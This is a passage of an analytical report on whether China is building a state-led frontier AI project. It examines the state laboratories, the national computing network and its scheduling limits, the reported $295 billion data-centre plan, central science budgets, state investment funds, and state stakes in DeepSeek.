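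On this evidence, no state laboratory looks able to lead a frontier project with its own resources, though Shanghai comes closest. But the host of such a project could rely on other organizations, as the special committee of 1962 did. Shanghai could be the host if the leadership gave it authority over the companies, and its experience running large training jobs would help. Outsiders can see no sign that it has this authority.

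### The AI science system of December 2025

On 23 December 2025 the operators of the national supercomputing network, SCNet, opened an AI system that carries out research tasks. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and an AI agent splits it into steps, assigns computing power, runs the simulations, analyses the results and writes a report (*China launches super-powered AI science system*, *South China Morning Post*, republished in Malaysia's *The Star*). The system covers nearly 100 types of research task in fields such as materials science and biotechnology. According to the operators, work that took a day now takes about an hour.

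The article presents the system as China's rival to the Genesis Mission, an "AI Manhattan Project" in the article's words, which President Trump had announced a month earlier. Both projects connect AI agents to national supercomputers to speed up science, but China is unlikely to have built its system in a month as a reply. SCNet dates from 2023, and the AI Plus directive had called for AI in scientific research in August 2025. The article also treats Genesis as Washington's answer to AI Plus, so it presents each country as responding to the other.

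The American effort looks more like a project. The Department of Energy leads it and is to train models on the government's scientific data. The department had 60 days to name 20 national challenges and 270 days to show a working system. The article names no comparable lead, deadline or set of problems on the Chinese side. It contrasts the American timetable with a Chinese system that is already "deployed at scale", but it describes the thousand or so institutions on the network as "potential" users. Their number measures access and is little evidence of how much research anyone has done.

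SCNet's system is a shared utility whose agent assigns computing power to whatever the user wants to study. Developers also distribute their work through the network, and six models from state laboratories, a state telecoms company and a private firm joined its library in the month before *China Science Daily*'s report of September 2026. The Genesis Mission is also not a single frontier project in the sense used here, because its purpose is scientific discovery and American companies are still competing to build the best general models. The comparison shows that both governments want AI in their laboratories, but it is poor evidence that either has started a Manhattan Project for AI.

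### Changes at a laboratory that would matter

Five changes would suggest that a laboratory was taking on a larger role. The public record on these institutions is mostly papers, model releases and conference speeches. One of the five changes, an end to publication, would quickly be visible in that record, but the other four could be missed.

A merger would matter most if it joined groups that now use different methods, such as BIGAI and the Academy's Institute of Automation, or if it brought a company's model team into a state laboratory. Joint releases like ScienceOne 100 are much weaker evidence of mobilization because the participants keep their own budgets and leaders. No such merger appears in coverage of the laboratories' work through December 2026.

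A transfer to central supervision would end a city's control over a laboratory, but on its own it would be weak evidence of AI mobilization. Peng Cheng moved from provincial to national rank years ago, and Chinese companies kept training competing models. A transfer of the Shanghai laboratory would be more interesting because its models are stronger, but its existing link to Pujiang makes a transfer hard to detect. A published appointment or a document naming a new supervising body would be clearer evidence than a new nameplate. Neither has surfaced for the Shanghai laboratory or the Beijing institutes.

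Seconded engineers work at the laboratory while their company keeps their jobs open. Ordinary collaboration can look much the same. Huawei's engineers worked with Peng Cheng on PanGu-α, and Xu Disheng has a university post as well as his position in Shanghai. A stronger sign of mobilization would be groups of engineers from rival companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, working in the same laboratory at the same time. Author lists might reveal such a group, although a secret project would keep its engineers' names off papers. The reports on the 2026 models describe no such group.

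Exclusive use of a large cluster would show that a laboratory had priority over other users. The cluster would need tens of thousands of advanced chips to be relevant to frontier training, and its operators would have to turn other customers away. The Wuhan centre instead added users as it grew. Peng Cheng's own machine was large by the standards of 2020, but the PanGu-α training run used only half of its chips. There is no public evidence that any of the four had a cluster of the necessary size to itself by December 2026.

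The Shanghai laboratory had clearly not stopped publishing. On 25 November 2026 its InternLM team released Sage-Interaction, a model for live conversation that can listen while it speaks. 杨 (2026), in *上海AI Lab开源全双工多模态模型Sage-Interaction*, notes that the team published both the code and the model, which it had built on another developer's MiniCPM-o. Sage-Interaction has only 9 billion parameters, and a laboratory could keep publishing small models while hiding its best one. The September releases are therefore more reassuring, since developers could also download Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn. If the laboratory released only small models for a year while its researchers still worked on large ones, that would be a reason to reconsider this assessment.

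## The national computing network and the 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan

A state laboratory would need other organizations' chips to train a leading model, and the national computing network is meant to let organizations share chips. The network grew out of an earlier effort to move data centres west, and in 2026 the leadership made it one of "Six Networks" of infrastructure. In June Bloomberg reported a draft plan to spend about $295 billion on it. How useful the network would be to a single frontier project depends on whether distant machines can work on one training run and whether the state can decide who uses machines it does not own.

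### From cheap western power to the Six Networks

The state launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2022 to steer demand for computing from the crowded east coast to western regions with plenty of electricity. According to 聯合新聞網, the programme has eight hub regions, from the Beijing area and the Yangtze delta to Guizhou and Gansu, and ten clusters of data centres. It relied mainly on price. In Xinhua's *内蒙古：“绿色算力”赋能“东数西算”* (2024), a manager in Inner Mongolia's Horinger cluster says his electricity costs are about two-thirds lower than a Beijing site's. Local officials reserved land for wind and solar farms and gave data centres a favourable tariff. The manager's company also ran a shared platform with more than 100 partner companies. Xinhua describes incentives to build in the chosen regions but mentions no requirement to share machines.

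Regions mostly built computing capacity for their own use and to different standards, creating what Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) calls "computing islands". The national computing network is supposed to connect them. According to Science and Technology Daily's *全国一体化算力网加快建设* (2026), by the end of 2025 the hubs were linked by 145 trunk cables, and data took no more than 20 milliseconds to travel from any province to a hub.

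In April 2026 the Politburo grouped the computing network with water, the power grid, communications, underground city pipes and logistics. The NDRC then began preparing a plan for each of the six networks, and provinces started drafting their own. Yicai's *“六张网”建设加快推进* (2026) reports that Sichuan alone had lined up 497 major projects worth 1.89 trillion yuan across the six by August.

Much of the motive is economic. Xinhua reported that at a July meeting the State Council valued the Six Networks for steadying investment and raising consumption. In late September the council asked for the networks' projects to start early, as part of a package to counter the slowdown that also included measures for the housing market. Beijing would have had a reason to build data centres in 2026 even if its leaders had no interest in frontier models, so the construction alone is weak evidence of a race to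 build one.

### How scheduling works

Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory, told Guiyang Daily that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity. In practice, a scheduling platform is something like a booking system. Owners list their machines with chip type, software, location and price. A user submits a job, and the platform looks for a site with suitable chips, enough free time and a fast enough connection. The data travel over fibre to the site, which runs the job and returns the results. Jobs that can wait run at quiet hours or wherever machines are idle.

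The core site of the national supercomputing network, in Zhengzhou, has 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips and also schedules jobs at other centres. A manager at the local subsidiary of Sugon, a supplier, says this raised use across the whole network from under 50 percent to full load, which would be remarkable for a whole network.

A separate national service platform runs a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). By the end of September the platform had gathered 362 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of computing power, 聯合新聞網 reports, while the country had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing in all. If all the platform's capacity is for AI, that is about 14 percent of the total. Its nominal capacity equals that of about 360,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it is spread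 across many sites and owners.

CFi.CN's *算力网加速统一调度* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, puts a much higher share of China's AI computing, about 60 percent, on a national monitoring and scheduling platform. The two figures probably measure different things, since an owner can report to the government how busy its machines are without offering them to anyone.

The customers seem to come from a wide range of fields, as a utility's do. In Hubei, where the province issues vouchers for computing, the main users work in chip design, health care, research and animation.

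### Why linked sites are not one cluster

Sharing spare capacity works well when jobs are independent. A data centre in Guizhou can process a hospital's scans while one in Gansu renders an animation studio's frames, and neither job has to wait for the other. But training a large model is a single job split across thousands of chips, which have to combine their updates to the model after every step before the next can begin.

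Bandwidth is one obstacle. If a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Hubei has built links between its cities that carry 400 gigabits a second. One such link would need 40 seconds to send the set once, which is often longer than a whole training step in a large cluster. A route can carry many of these channels, so a project with its own fibre could send the set much faster.

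Adding more fibre does not eliminate delay. Engineers often split each layer of a model across several chips, which then have to exchange results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, a step involves 400 exchanges. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, the chips would spend 8 seconds of every step waiting. Inside one building, where an exchange might take 10 microseconds, they would wait 4 milliseconds.

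Mixing different kinds of chips adds to the difficulty. When all the chips must finish a step together, the slowest ones determine the speed. Huawei's and Nvidia's chips also run on different software, so engineers have to adapt and test the code for each. A scheduling platform avoids these problems by sending each job to one kind of chip, but that doesn't help if the job needs every chip at once.

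Data centres that are far apart can still train a model together. Engineers can keep the constant exchanges of data inside each site and merge the sites' results only after hundreds of training steps, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites. But each site then has to be large. Other parts of frontier work are easy to divide among sites, such as running a finished model or generating the millions of practice answers used in reinforcement learning. A frontier developer could therefore do much of its work on the national network, but would still want at least one very large cluster.

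China has some large computing clusters. CFi.CN counts 20 clusters of 10,000 chips and one of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Yicai describes a centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, as the world's largest on a single site, with 160 megawatts of power and the ability to run a million chips in parallel. It can't be running that many now, because each chip would get only 160 watts, and an H100 can draw 700. The centre's claimed computing power is also a million petaflops. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) gives nearly a third of that, 363,000 petaflops, for all of Inner Mongolia in August. If each chip takes about 1.2 kilowatts including cooling, 160 megawatts would support around 130,000 of them. That is still plenty for a serious training run, and control of one such site would be more useful to a frontier project than access to hundreds of small ones.

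The small ones often have the wrong chips as well. In November *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, complained that companies backed by local governments had bought low- and mid-range chips that cannot keep up with large models. According to etnet's summary, the article contrasts them with the big internet companies, which have bought advanced chips and keep them fully busy. So the spare capacity that a network can share is mostly of little use to a frontier project.

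### Bloomberg's account of the $295 billion plan

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to build connected computing hubs across the country for about $295 billion over five years. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* gives the cost as around 2 trillion yuan.

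State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and keep them connected. At least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, largely shutting out Nvidia and AMD. The aim is to join scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from sovereign debt, including special government bonds that typically run for more than ten years, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would cover the rest. With the power grid included, the total could reach at least $735 billion.

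The figure excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside their data centres. The plan was at an early stage of discussion and the details could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two operators did not respond to requests for comment.

Even if every detail is right, the plan is an infrastructure programme with many customers. Bloomberg links it to the use of AI in health care, transport and city management, and quotes a Forrester analyst who expects companies in finance, manufacturing and logistics to get cheaper computing. The people who described the plan did not mention any model or laboratory that would have priority access to the machines.

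Several similar figures are easy to confuse. Central state companies plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan in the Six Networks in 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026). That sum covers one year and all six networks, so it does not confirm Bloomberg's 2 trillion, which is for data centres over five years. The NDRC's estimate of more than 7 trillion yuan is also for 2026 and includes "related key areas" outside the six. TelecomTV gives the 7 trillion without a time frame, so it could be mistaken for a multi-year budget.

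### $59 billion a year against $725 billion

The plan's $295 billion averages $59 billion a year over five years. Bloomberg compares the plan with the roughly $725 billion that American technology companies intend to spend on AI in 2026. TelecomTV identifies the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The $725 billion is about 12 times the Chinese annual average, and at that rate the four companies would spend China's five-year total in about five months.

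The comparison puts Chinese state spending next to American corporate spending, so it understates what China as a whole will spend. A dollar also buys more construction in China, where labour and components cost less and local governments offer incentives, but Chinese chips are generally less powerful than Nvidia's best. The American companies' capital budgets usually include items that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and many of their data centres are outside the United States. The figure of $59 billion a year also assumes even spending, but a network that has to be connected by 2028 would probably need more of its money early.

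The gap is good evidence that the state is not trying to match American spending through this plan, but much weaker evidence about whether it is funding a single frontier project, which would need only part of the money. If an installed chip costs $40,000, including its share of the building and network, 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion, or about 7 percent of one year's $59 billion. The plan could therefore include a large cluster reserved for one model without any visible change in the total.

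### What officials have adopted since

On 18 June the NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, answered questions about the network. She did not confirm the $295 billion figure or mention Bloomberg's other details, according to China.com.cn's record, *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). She said market forces would play the decisive role in construction, with the government coordinating and guiding. She also promised more monitoring of computing resources and "market-based scheduling", but conceded that the technology and rules for scheduling still needed breakthroughs.

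MIIT followed on 7 September with a five-year plan for the information and communications industry, which sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, as China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026) reports. The target is rather undemanding. Capacity at the end of September was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, and at that rate China would pass 9,800 exaflops early in 2028. Planners who wanted the industry to grow faster than it already was would have set a higher target.

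Four days later Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that discussed the network. According to Xinhua, the council called for an orderly layout, stronger monitoring and scheduling, and better planning of power supply alongside data centres. It also called for better use of market mechanisms and support for companies in pooling resources. The account omitted "decisive" and "market-based", which the June briefing had used, the latter to describe scheduling. Reading this as a shift away from markets would be a false alarm like the one over the 2024 work report. The June words came from a spokeswoman and the September words from the cabinet, and in Xinhua's own explanation of the meeting a computing executive still gives market forces the decisive role. *Study Times* also used "decisive" in November.

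Xi visited a computing site in Ulanqab on 16 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* (2026), which quotes Xinhua's report at length, reports that he called Eastern Data, Western Computing and the national network an important decision of the Central Committee. He asked for finished projects to run efficiently and for later ones to open on time. He also wanted computing planned together with electricity and water, and the digital economy tied more closely to the rest of the economy. The visit shows that the network has support at the very top. The quoted remarks do not mention any particular model or which users should come first.

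His choice of Ulanqab is also informative. By June, the city had attracted 89 data-centre projects with total investment of over 500 billion yuan. Their owners include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Apple. The city intends to help train large models for the whole country, but for now rival developers are building there side by side. The State Council met in Beijing on the same day to review AI Plus and stressed practical use as a way to bring about new technology, 聯合新聞網 reports.

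In October, the Party's cyberspace commission published a national informatization plan that includes commitments to speed up the network and explore computing in space (Yicai quotes the passage). On 26 November, MIIT, the cyberspace regulator and the NDRC issued the plan for the next-generation communications network. It covers connections within data centres, between them, and between them and users, according to IT Home's *6G 网络建设适时开展*. bdnews24.com's *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) adds that the plan aims for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Clusters of that size are useful for training, but the plan calls for more than one, and China already has about 20.

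By then officials had publicly adopted the network, its layout and a capacity target, but not the $295 billion, the 80 percent rule for Chinese technology, the operators' share of the work or the 2028 date. The financing is also unsettled. Brokers whose research CFi.CN summarizes expect new investment on the order of a trillion yuan or more by 2030, mostly from companies, whereas Bloomberg's sources expect most of the funding to come from sovereign debt. Both could be partly right if state operators spend money that the government has raised for them, but no published budget shows how the work will be funded.

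### The clause that would turn sharing into pooling

The shared utility would become a pooled project if a clause let a named body requisition computing power from private owners or require them to reserve it for a single user. The table shows how far the public texts and statements go toward such a clause.

| Text or statement | What it means for data-centre owners | Power to requisition or reserve |
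|---|---|---|
| Eastern Data, Western Computing, 2022 | Cheaper power in the hub regions | None |
| NDRC briefing, June 2026 | Monitoring and market-based scheduling | None |
| MIIT plan, September 2026 | Cooling and other overheads below 20 percent of the computers' own electricity use, at new large sites | None |
| State Council meeting, September 2026 | Orderly siting, more monitoring and scheduling, support for companies | None |
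| Informatization plan, October 2026 | A better balance of general, AI and supercomputing capacity | None in the published passage |
| Communications plan, November 2026 | Faster links and larger clusters | None reported |

The firmest requirement is about electricity. News reports only summarize some of these plans and could omit a short clause, but a power to take Alibaba's chips would have alarmed investors and made headlines.

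The language leaves some room for a change. Officials like to compare the network with the power grid, and the Chinese word for scheduling, *diaodu*, also means dispatch on the grid, where power stations must follow the dispatcher's orders. Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission, toured computing sites in May and called for a unified network that would integrate "dispersed resources". But Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026) reports that he asked for a market-oriented approach and gives the network's purpose as meeting "diverse demands", whereas a single frontier project would have one overriding demand.

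The monitoring platform is gradually producing a list of where chips are and how heavily their owners use them. The government would need such a list before it could requisition chips, but it would also need one to stop provinces building data centres that nobody uses, which was *Study Times*' worry. The platform's growth is therefore consistent with either purpose.

The lack of such a clause is weaker evidence than it looks. China's 2010 National Defence Mobilization Law already lets governments requisition civilian resources once the state has ordered a mobilization, so an emergency project would not need new wording in a computing plan. The state can also reserve its own machines without requisitioning anything. If China Mobile and China Telecom end up running most of the new data centres, as Bloomberg's sources expect, the leadership could internally instruct one of these state companies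 to give one of the largest centres to a single user. Outsiders would be more likely to learn of this from customers who lost access than from a published document.

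## The science budget, state investment funds and the stake in DeepSeek

A government that reserved a large cluster for one model would have to pay for it, so the public accounts are a good place to look for a frontier project. China publishes a lot of financial data, but mostly as totals too large to show a single project. Much of the state's AI money also goes to companies as investment, which isn't counted as science spending. In 2026 the state invested some of this money in DeepSeek, and company records show fairly clearly what it got in return.

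### How the public budget fits together

Each March the finance ministry tells the legislature what the government spent last year and what it plans to spend this year. The legislature approved the 2026 report on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The report covers four budgets, which CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains. The general public budget, funded mostly by taxes, pays for schools, defence and research. The government funds budget takes in money from land sales and special bonds and spends it mainly on construction. The state capital budget collects part of the profits of state companies and returns some of it to them as investment. The social insurance budget pays for pensions and medical care.

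Each budget has a central part and a local part. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), general public spending came to 28.7 trillion yuan in 2025, and local governments spent 85 percent of it. The central government spent 4.3 trillion yuan itself and transferred another 10.2 trillion to the provinces. The science figure that makes headlines each March covers only part of the 4.3 trillion. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) notes that local governments pay for a much larger share of science spending than of defence or diplomacy spending, so the headline figure leaves out a lot of public research money.

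The report gives sums for only seven main kinds of central spending, including defence, education, science and interest on debt, and it does not break down the defence figure. The seven sums add up to about 3.59 trillion yuan. The remaining 717 billion or so, nearly twice the science figure, went to purposes the report does not list.

Individual departments also publish budgets, but these can leave out useful detail. The 2026 budget of Shanghai's science commission, 上海市科学技术委员会's *上海市2026年市级单位预算*, has nine tables. It separates basic spending, which keeps the commission running, from project spending on particular tasks. One table breaks down basic spending by economic type, such as wages, but no table does this for project spending, which would include any purchase of AI chips. The sections on the commission's functions and internal structure contain only the word "omitted". China's Budget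 Law also exempts state secrets from publication, so a classified project would not have to appear in a published departmental budget.

### Central science spending, 2024 to 2026

The central government spent about 362 billion yuan on science and technology in 2024 and 387.7 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend 426.42 billion in 2026. The 2024 figure is calculated from the ministry's statement that spending rose 7.1 percent in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*, reports that the 10 percent increase planned for 2026 is the fastest among the major categories. Total central spending is due to grow 5.5 percent.

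The 10 percent increase for 2026 compares planned spending with what the government actually spent in 2025. The government used 97.4 percent of its 2025 science budget, so that year's plan was about 398 billion yuan. It had also planned 10 percent growth for 2025, but spending grew 7.1 percent. The 2026 plan is about 7 percent larger than the 2025 plan.

The ministry planned to raise the science budget by 10 percent in 2026, the same rate it had set for 2024 and 2025, according to Trivium China's *Science budget to rise 10% for third year* (2026). This weakens MERICS's suggestion that the 2026 increase could mean science has become a higher priority, which rests on a comparison with national science spending, which rose only 27 percent in the six years to 2025. Science's share of central spending has also grown slowly, from 8 percent in 2008 to an expected share of about 9.4 percent in 2026,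 according to Asia News Network's *China's sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*. A large new project would probably have caused a sharper increase.

Basic research is the fastest-growing part of the 2026 total, up 16.3 percent, according to INP's *China raises 2026 science and technology spending to 426.4 billion yuan* (2026). Training a leading model is mostly very large-scale engineering, so most of the extra money is probably going to other work, though officials have some freedom in what they call basic research.

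### How much of it is for AI

None of these figures covers AI alone. In its account of science spending in 2025, the finance ministry mentions major national programmes, core technologies and "forward-looking planning for a number of major science and technology projects", but it does not name a field, so the planned projects may or may not include AI.

The budget's most direct link to AI is the national AI megaproject, part of Innovation 2030, a group of large state research projects meant to run until the end of the decade. CSIS lists AI alongside quantum technology, space, deep-sea research, neural technology and biotechnology, and says high science spending has helped pay for all of them. Neither CSIS nor the ministry's science budget line gives a figure for any single project.

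ChinaTalk gives a figure of about $300 million (about 2 billion yuan) for an earlier AI megaproject, which seems to be this one. If the government had spent all of it in 2026, it would have taken up about 0.5 percent of the central science line. The true AI share is higher because AI research also gets money through the National Natural Science Foundation, the national laboratories and the universities. Outsiders cannot say how much higher, so an estimate that multiplies the science budget by an assumed AI percentage is only as reliable as that assumption.

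### Investment funds, local money and vouchers

Much public money never passes through the four budgets. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, puts the combined deficit of the budgets at just over 8 percent of GDP for 2026. The International Monetary Fund, which also counts local governments' financing companies and investment funds, expects a deficit of 14.2 percent. The difference, about 6 percent of GDP, is borrowing and spending that the finance ministry's definitions leave out.

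The best-known state investment fund for AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has about $8.2 billion, or some 60 billion yuan at the exchange rate of early 2025. That is the fund's total size, so it is not directly comparable to the 426 billion yuan that the central government plans to spend on science in a single year. RAND's map of Chinese AI policy shows the fund covering every layer of the industry, from robots and software to data centres and chips. Like the chip fund, it buys shares in companies.

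Such funds are only faintly visible in the budget. The finance ministry says spending from the central state capital budget fell by 16.6 percent in 2025 mainly because the state took back part of its capital from government investment funds, but it does not name the funds. Spending from the same budget is due to rise to 147.6 billion yuan in 2026, with most of the increase going to central state companies, according to figures relayed by gmt8press. A large new payment into an AI fund might show up there as an unexplained rise.

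Provinces and cities run guidance funds, in which the government puts up part of the capital and invites banks, companies and private investors to add the rest. The local government usually expects some local benefit in return. In March 2025 a Hangzhou city fund and other investors put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu, a model developer based in Beijing, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which cited Reuters. Zhipu said it would use the money to improve its models and serve companies in Hangzhou's province and the Yangtze delta. Three months earlier it had raised 3 billion yuan from investors that included a state-backed group in Beijing.

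Those reasons come partly from how the Party judges local leaders. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, list jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation, and social stability as criteria. A mayor gains little on any of these by helping a rival city's company build the best model in China.

Spending on compute vouchers is even more dispersed. It falls under different headings in many local budgets, and there is no published national total. RAND considers some of China's AI policy wasteful, including how it allocates chips among companies.

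The number of recipients matters more here than the total. If the state spends 60 billion yuan on shares in sixty companies, at 1 billion yuan each, every company keeps its own managers, staff and chips, and most will compete with some of the others. If it grants the whole sum to one laboratory to build one model, someone has to specify the model, check progress and explain a failure to the leadership. The grant also needs a contract or order that names the recipient.

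### What the state bought in DeepSeek

DeepSeek had long refused outside money and relied on its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In the spring of 2026 it turned to outside investors to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters story. Beforehand, in April, Liang raised his direct stake from 1 percent to 34 percent, according to company data cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* (2026). Together with affiliated groups, he controlled 89.5 percent.

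In May the *Financial Times* reported that the state's chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's funding round. Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари* relays the story and adds that the fund had not publicly backed any other developer of large language models. When the round closed in July, the company registry showed two new shareholders, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The national AI fund held about 0.28 percent and a partnership held 8.52 percent. The investors named in the partnership, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, account for nearly all of it, so the chip fund cannot have led the round either directly or through the partnership.

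According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its votes and could sell at any time, while the other investors had to invest through the partnership, which Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The registry confirms the structure but does not show the votes or the five-year rule. Reuters, which reported the terms, could not verify them.

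A second round followed in the autumn, and its investors appeared in the registry in November. According to the registry records described in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), a second partnership had taken in 31 new partners. Tencent and CATL were the largest, with about 9.6 percent of the partnership each. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities, a brokerage whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, had about 7.7 percent each, and China Telecom had about 2.9 percent.

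| | Registry records and stock-exchange filings | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| First round, total | Outside investors got 8.8 percent, at a price that values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan | About 51 billion yuan, including some 20 billion from Liang |
| National AI fund | About 0.28 percent, held directly | Has votes and may sell at any time |
| Second round, total | The new partnership holds about 17 percent of DeepSeek | About 105.5 billion yuan |
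| State money in the second round | China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities hold about 18 percent of the partnership | 27 percent of the round |
| Control | Liang owns 99 percent of the firm that manages both partnerships | Other first-round investors have no votes |
| Board seat or veto for the state | Not shown | Not reported |
| Conditions on chips or releases | Not shown | Not reported |

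DeepSeek has not confirmed either sum, but both are probably about right, judging by the records. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, 8.8 percent of the company is worth about 31 billion, and adding Liang's reported 20 billion gives the reported 51 billion. For the second round, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives the new partnership 17.3 percent of a company valued at 615.5 billion yuan, or about 106 billion. The registry alone would have been badly misleading, because it records contributions of only 3.4 billion yuan to the second partnership.

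The AI fund's 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek was worth about 1 billion yuan at the first-round price, or less than 2 percent of the fund's total size. If 27 percent of the second round was state capital, state investors own another 4.7 percent, for a total of only about 5 percent. They hold most of it through a partnership that Liang controls.

A small stake can still give an investor power over a company. State-linked funds have taken stakes of about 1 percent in units of some Chinese internet companies, along with a board seat. A shareholders' agreement at DeepSeek could include a veto over exports or releases, and nobody would have to disclose it. The blanks in the last two rows therefore mean only that no such right is public.

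The timing makes it less likely that the AI fund's investment came with a condition about chips. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April, three months before the fund became a shareholder, and the model was already optimized to answer users' questions on Huawei's Ascend chips. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) mentions a later partnership with Huawei on programming tools, which continues this work. Beijing may well have encouraged the work, but it did not need shares in DeepSeek to do so.

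Liang told investors before the first funding round that he would put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and keep building open models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models. At about the same time, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering export controls on the most advanced models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have known about the plan, that officials may disagree, or that the plan may be narrower than a general closure. Any such control would apply to companies whether or not the state owned part of them.

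### Ordinary finance or a chosen champion

The special terms of the state's investment suggest that it has chosen DeepSeek as a national champion. In the first round, only the state could buy shares directly and vote them, which seems to have been deliberate. The second round brought in two state telecoms companies that run large data centres, and it was reportedly the largest venture investment ever in a Chinese AI company. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and attributes its valuation to its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support. If investors are right to expect that support, the state has in effect given DeepSeek a guarantee worth more than the shares it bought.

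The state has also been buying into DeepSeek's rivals. In May, Cheng (2026) reported in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* that Moonshot had taken money from a Beijing AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group, and China Mobile. China Mobile therefore owns part of both Moonshot and DeepSeek, which compete to build the best Chinese model. Cheng quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expects China Mobile to give Moonshot steadier access to computing power. DeepSeek's shareholders can hope for the same, but the two companies would then be competing for China Mobile's computing power.

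State ownership has not softened that competition. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the share prices of MiniMax and Zhipu fell after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheap and capable model, in September. State investors in DeepSeek were funding a model that hurt Zhipu, even though state investors in Hangzhou and Beijing had funded some of Zhipu's work. If the leadership had picked DeepSeek for a national project, it would have had good reason to arrange a merger, or at least a division of labour, before its own holdings began to lose value.

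The plan to list DeepSeek in Shanghai is also consistent with ordinary finance. CITIC Securities, which is preparing the listing, is one of the larger investors in the second round, so it would gain from a high share price. The AI fund is free to sell early, which matters more to an investor than to someone directing a mobilization. A listing would also require DeepSeek to publish accounts and name its main shareholders, which would be odd for a company about to begin secret work for the state.

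Cheng, writing in a state newspaper, describes a "national team" of investors gathering around "a select group" of AI champions. That seems the best description of what happened in 2026. The state is narrowing its support to a few developers, and it favours DeepSeek most. DeepSeek has more money and better political protection than a year earlier, but no published document gives it power over anyone else's chips or engineers. Some companies resist even this much state ownership because it can lose them customers abroad.

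### Would a frontier project show in the accounts?

DeepSeek's second funding round gives a rough idea of the money involved in a Chinese frontier effort. The company raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or about 35 billion yuan a year if spread over three years, and it is spending more heavily on data centres and new models. The sum indicates scale more than cost, because it partly reflects investors' enthusiasm and DeepSeek also had other money.

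| Where the 35 billion yuan might go | Size in billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Central science line, 2026 plan | 426 | 8 percent |
| Central state capital budget, 2026 plan | 148 | 24 percent |
| Special treasury bonds for major national strategies, 2025 | 800 | 4 percent |
| Official defence spending, 2025 | 1,785 | 2 percent |
| Central state companies' planned investment in the Six Networks, 2026 | About 2,000 | 2 percent |

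If the government added the project to the science line without cutting anything else, the line would grow by about 19 percent in 2026 instead of 10. Budget analysts would notice the change after three years of identical plans. But the government could keep the total at 426 billion yuan by cutting other research by about 8 percent. The total would then look normal, and scientists who lost their grants would be the first to notice.

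An extra 35 billion yuan would be noticeable in the state capital budget because that budget is small, but a reader would see only that some state companies had received more capital. The money would be easier to hide in spending from the special treasury bonds. In 2025 the 800 billion yuan for "major national strategies" and security paid for more than 1,400 projects, an average of under 0.6 billion each. A 35 billion yuan project would be very large by comparison, but the ministry's report does not list the projects. The bonds are also a likely source of money for the reported $295 billion data-centre plan, which could include a reserved cluster.

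The defence budget would be the easiest place to hide 35 billion yuan. China publishes it as a single figure, and 35 billion yuan is less than a third of its usual annual increase. CSIS cites leading estimates that put real military spending 30 to 40 percent above the published figure, which implies that outsiders already cannot see at least 535 billion yuan a year.

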